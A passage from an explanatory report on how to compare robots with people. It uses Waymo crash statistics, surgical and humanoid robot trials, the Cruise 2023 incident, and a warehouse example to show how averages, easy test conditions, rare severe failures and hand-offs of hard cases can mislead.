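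Figure's humanoids worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they put sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. In November 2025, the company reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Its targets were to load three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, within an 84-second cycle and with no human interventions during a shift. The reported totals average about two and a half minutes for every three parts, but this probably includes waiting for the production line.

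These figures come from the company itself, and they compare the robot with a target rather than with a person. A worker at the same station might finish in half the time and wait for the next set of parts. In that case, a robot that only just kept up would be as useful to the factory as the worker, but much slower at the task.

Laboratories more often compare a robot with an earlier version of itself than with a person. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose robot software, reported in November 2025 that robots running its π*0.6 model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, practice had more than doubled the number completed per hour. These results are strong evidence of improvement, but they don't show how the robots compare with people doing the same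 work.

General-purpose methods can also be much less reliable on delicate work. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several on following a surgeon's thread during stitching, a job that a human assistant normally does. They succeeded 50% to 75% of the time in ideal conditions. In a live trial, a surgeon and robot together completed 92% of the stitches, but a surgeon can work round an assistant's mistakes. To find out what the robot contributed, researchers would also need to test the surgeon with a human assistant and alone.

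### What an average can hide

#### Different kinds of error

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes combines very different results:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
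| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller set of two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. These counts don't show whether the Waymos contributed by braking unexpectedly. Waymos were struck from behind at a rate 40% lower than the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 65% lower to 3% higher.

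Jang found that in crashes between vehicles crossing paths at a junction, driverless cars were stationary 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. A stationary car may have stopped to avoid a collision, or stopped somewhere other drivers didn't expect. Investigators would have to examine the individual crashes to find out which.

Small samples can hide a problem with one group of road users, or suggest one that doesn't exist. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes. The true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger total for injuries now suggests that its rate is lower than the human rate.

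#### Easier conditions

A robot's success rate can fall sharply outside the conditions it trained in. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that controls a da Vinci surgical robot to pick up a surgical needle. One version succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a practice pad but only 1 of 20 on pig tissue, a drop too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Adding videos of real operations to the training data substantially improved results on real tissue.

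STAR's first-attempt success also fell, from 83% on artificial bowels to 66% in live pigs, where swelling and differences between animals made the work harder. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes the same pattern in robots trained for a single task, which can be nearly perfect in a controlled setting but fail when the objects or lighting change.

For driving, a baseline from the same streets removes much, but not all, of this problem. Waymo's cities get very little snow, and both its baseline and the institute's exclude freeways. So the results don't show how Waymo's cars would compare with people on an icy freeway.

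#### Rare but severe failures

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in those areas would have been involved in only about one over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. An 81% reduction in injury crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, because a robot might prevent many minor crashes and still cause a few fatal ones.

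The same problem is worse in surgery. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, and the injury can cause lifelong illness. A robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations without this injury to show that it was no worse than surgeons. Eight perfect operations show that the robot can do the job, but they are too few to show whether it injures the duct far more often than a surgeon does.

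A single severe failure can also matter more than average performance because of how people respond to it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Regulators would have learned little from Cruise's overall crash rate about whether its cars could detect a person trapped underneath.

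#### Hard cases handed back to people

When a robot takes the easy work and leaves the rest to people, comparing their error rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 items to pack, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. People get 1% of the easy items wrong and 10% of the hard ones. The warehouse then buys a robot that gets 2% of the easy items wrong and passes the hard ones to people:

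| | Easy items | Hard items | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pack everything | 9 mistakes | 10 mistakes | 19 |
| Robot packs the easy items | 18 mistakes by the robot | 10 mistakes by people | 28 |

After the change, the robot makes twice as many mistakes as people did on the same items, and the warehouse's total number of mistakes has risen by nearly half. The robot still looks more accurate than the workers because its error rate is 2% and theirs is 10%.

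If the robot instead got only 0.5% of the easy items wrong, the total number of mistakes would fall to between 14 and 15, even though the workers' error rate would still rise from 1.9% to 10%. A manager who looked only at the workers' figures might think they had become careless. Comparing the warehouse's total mistakes before and after the robot arrived avoids both misreadings, provided the mix of items stays the same.
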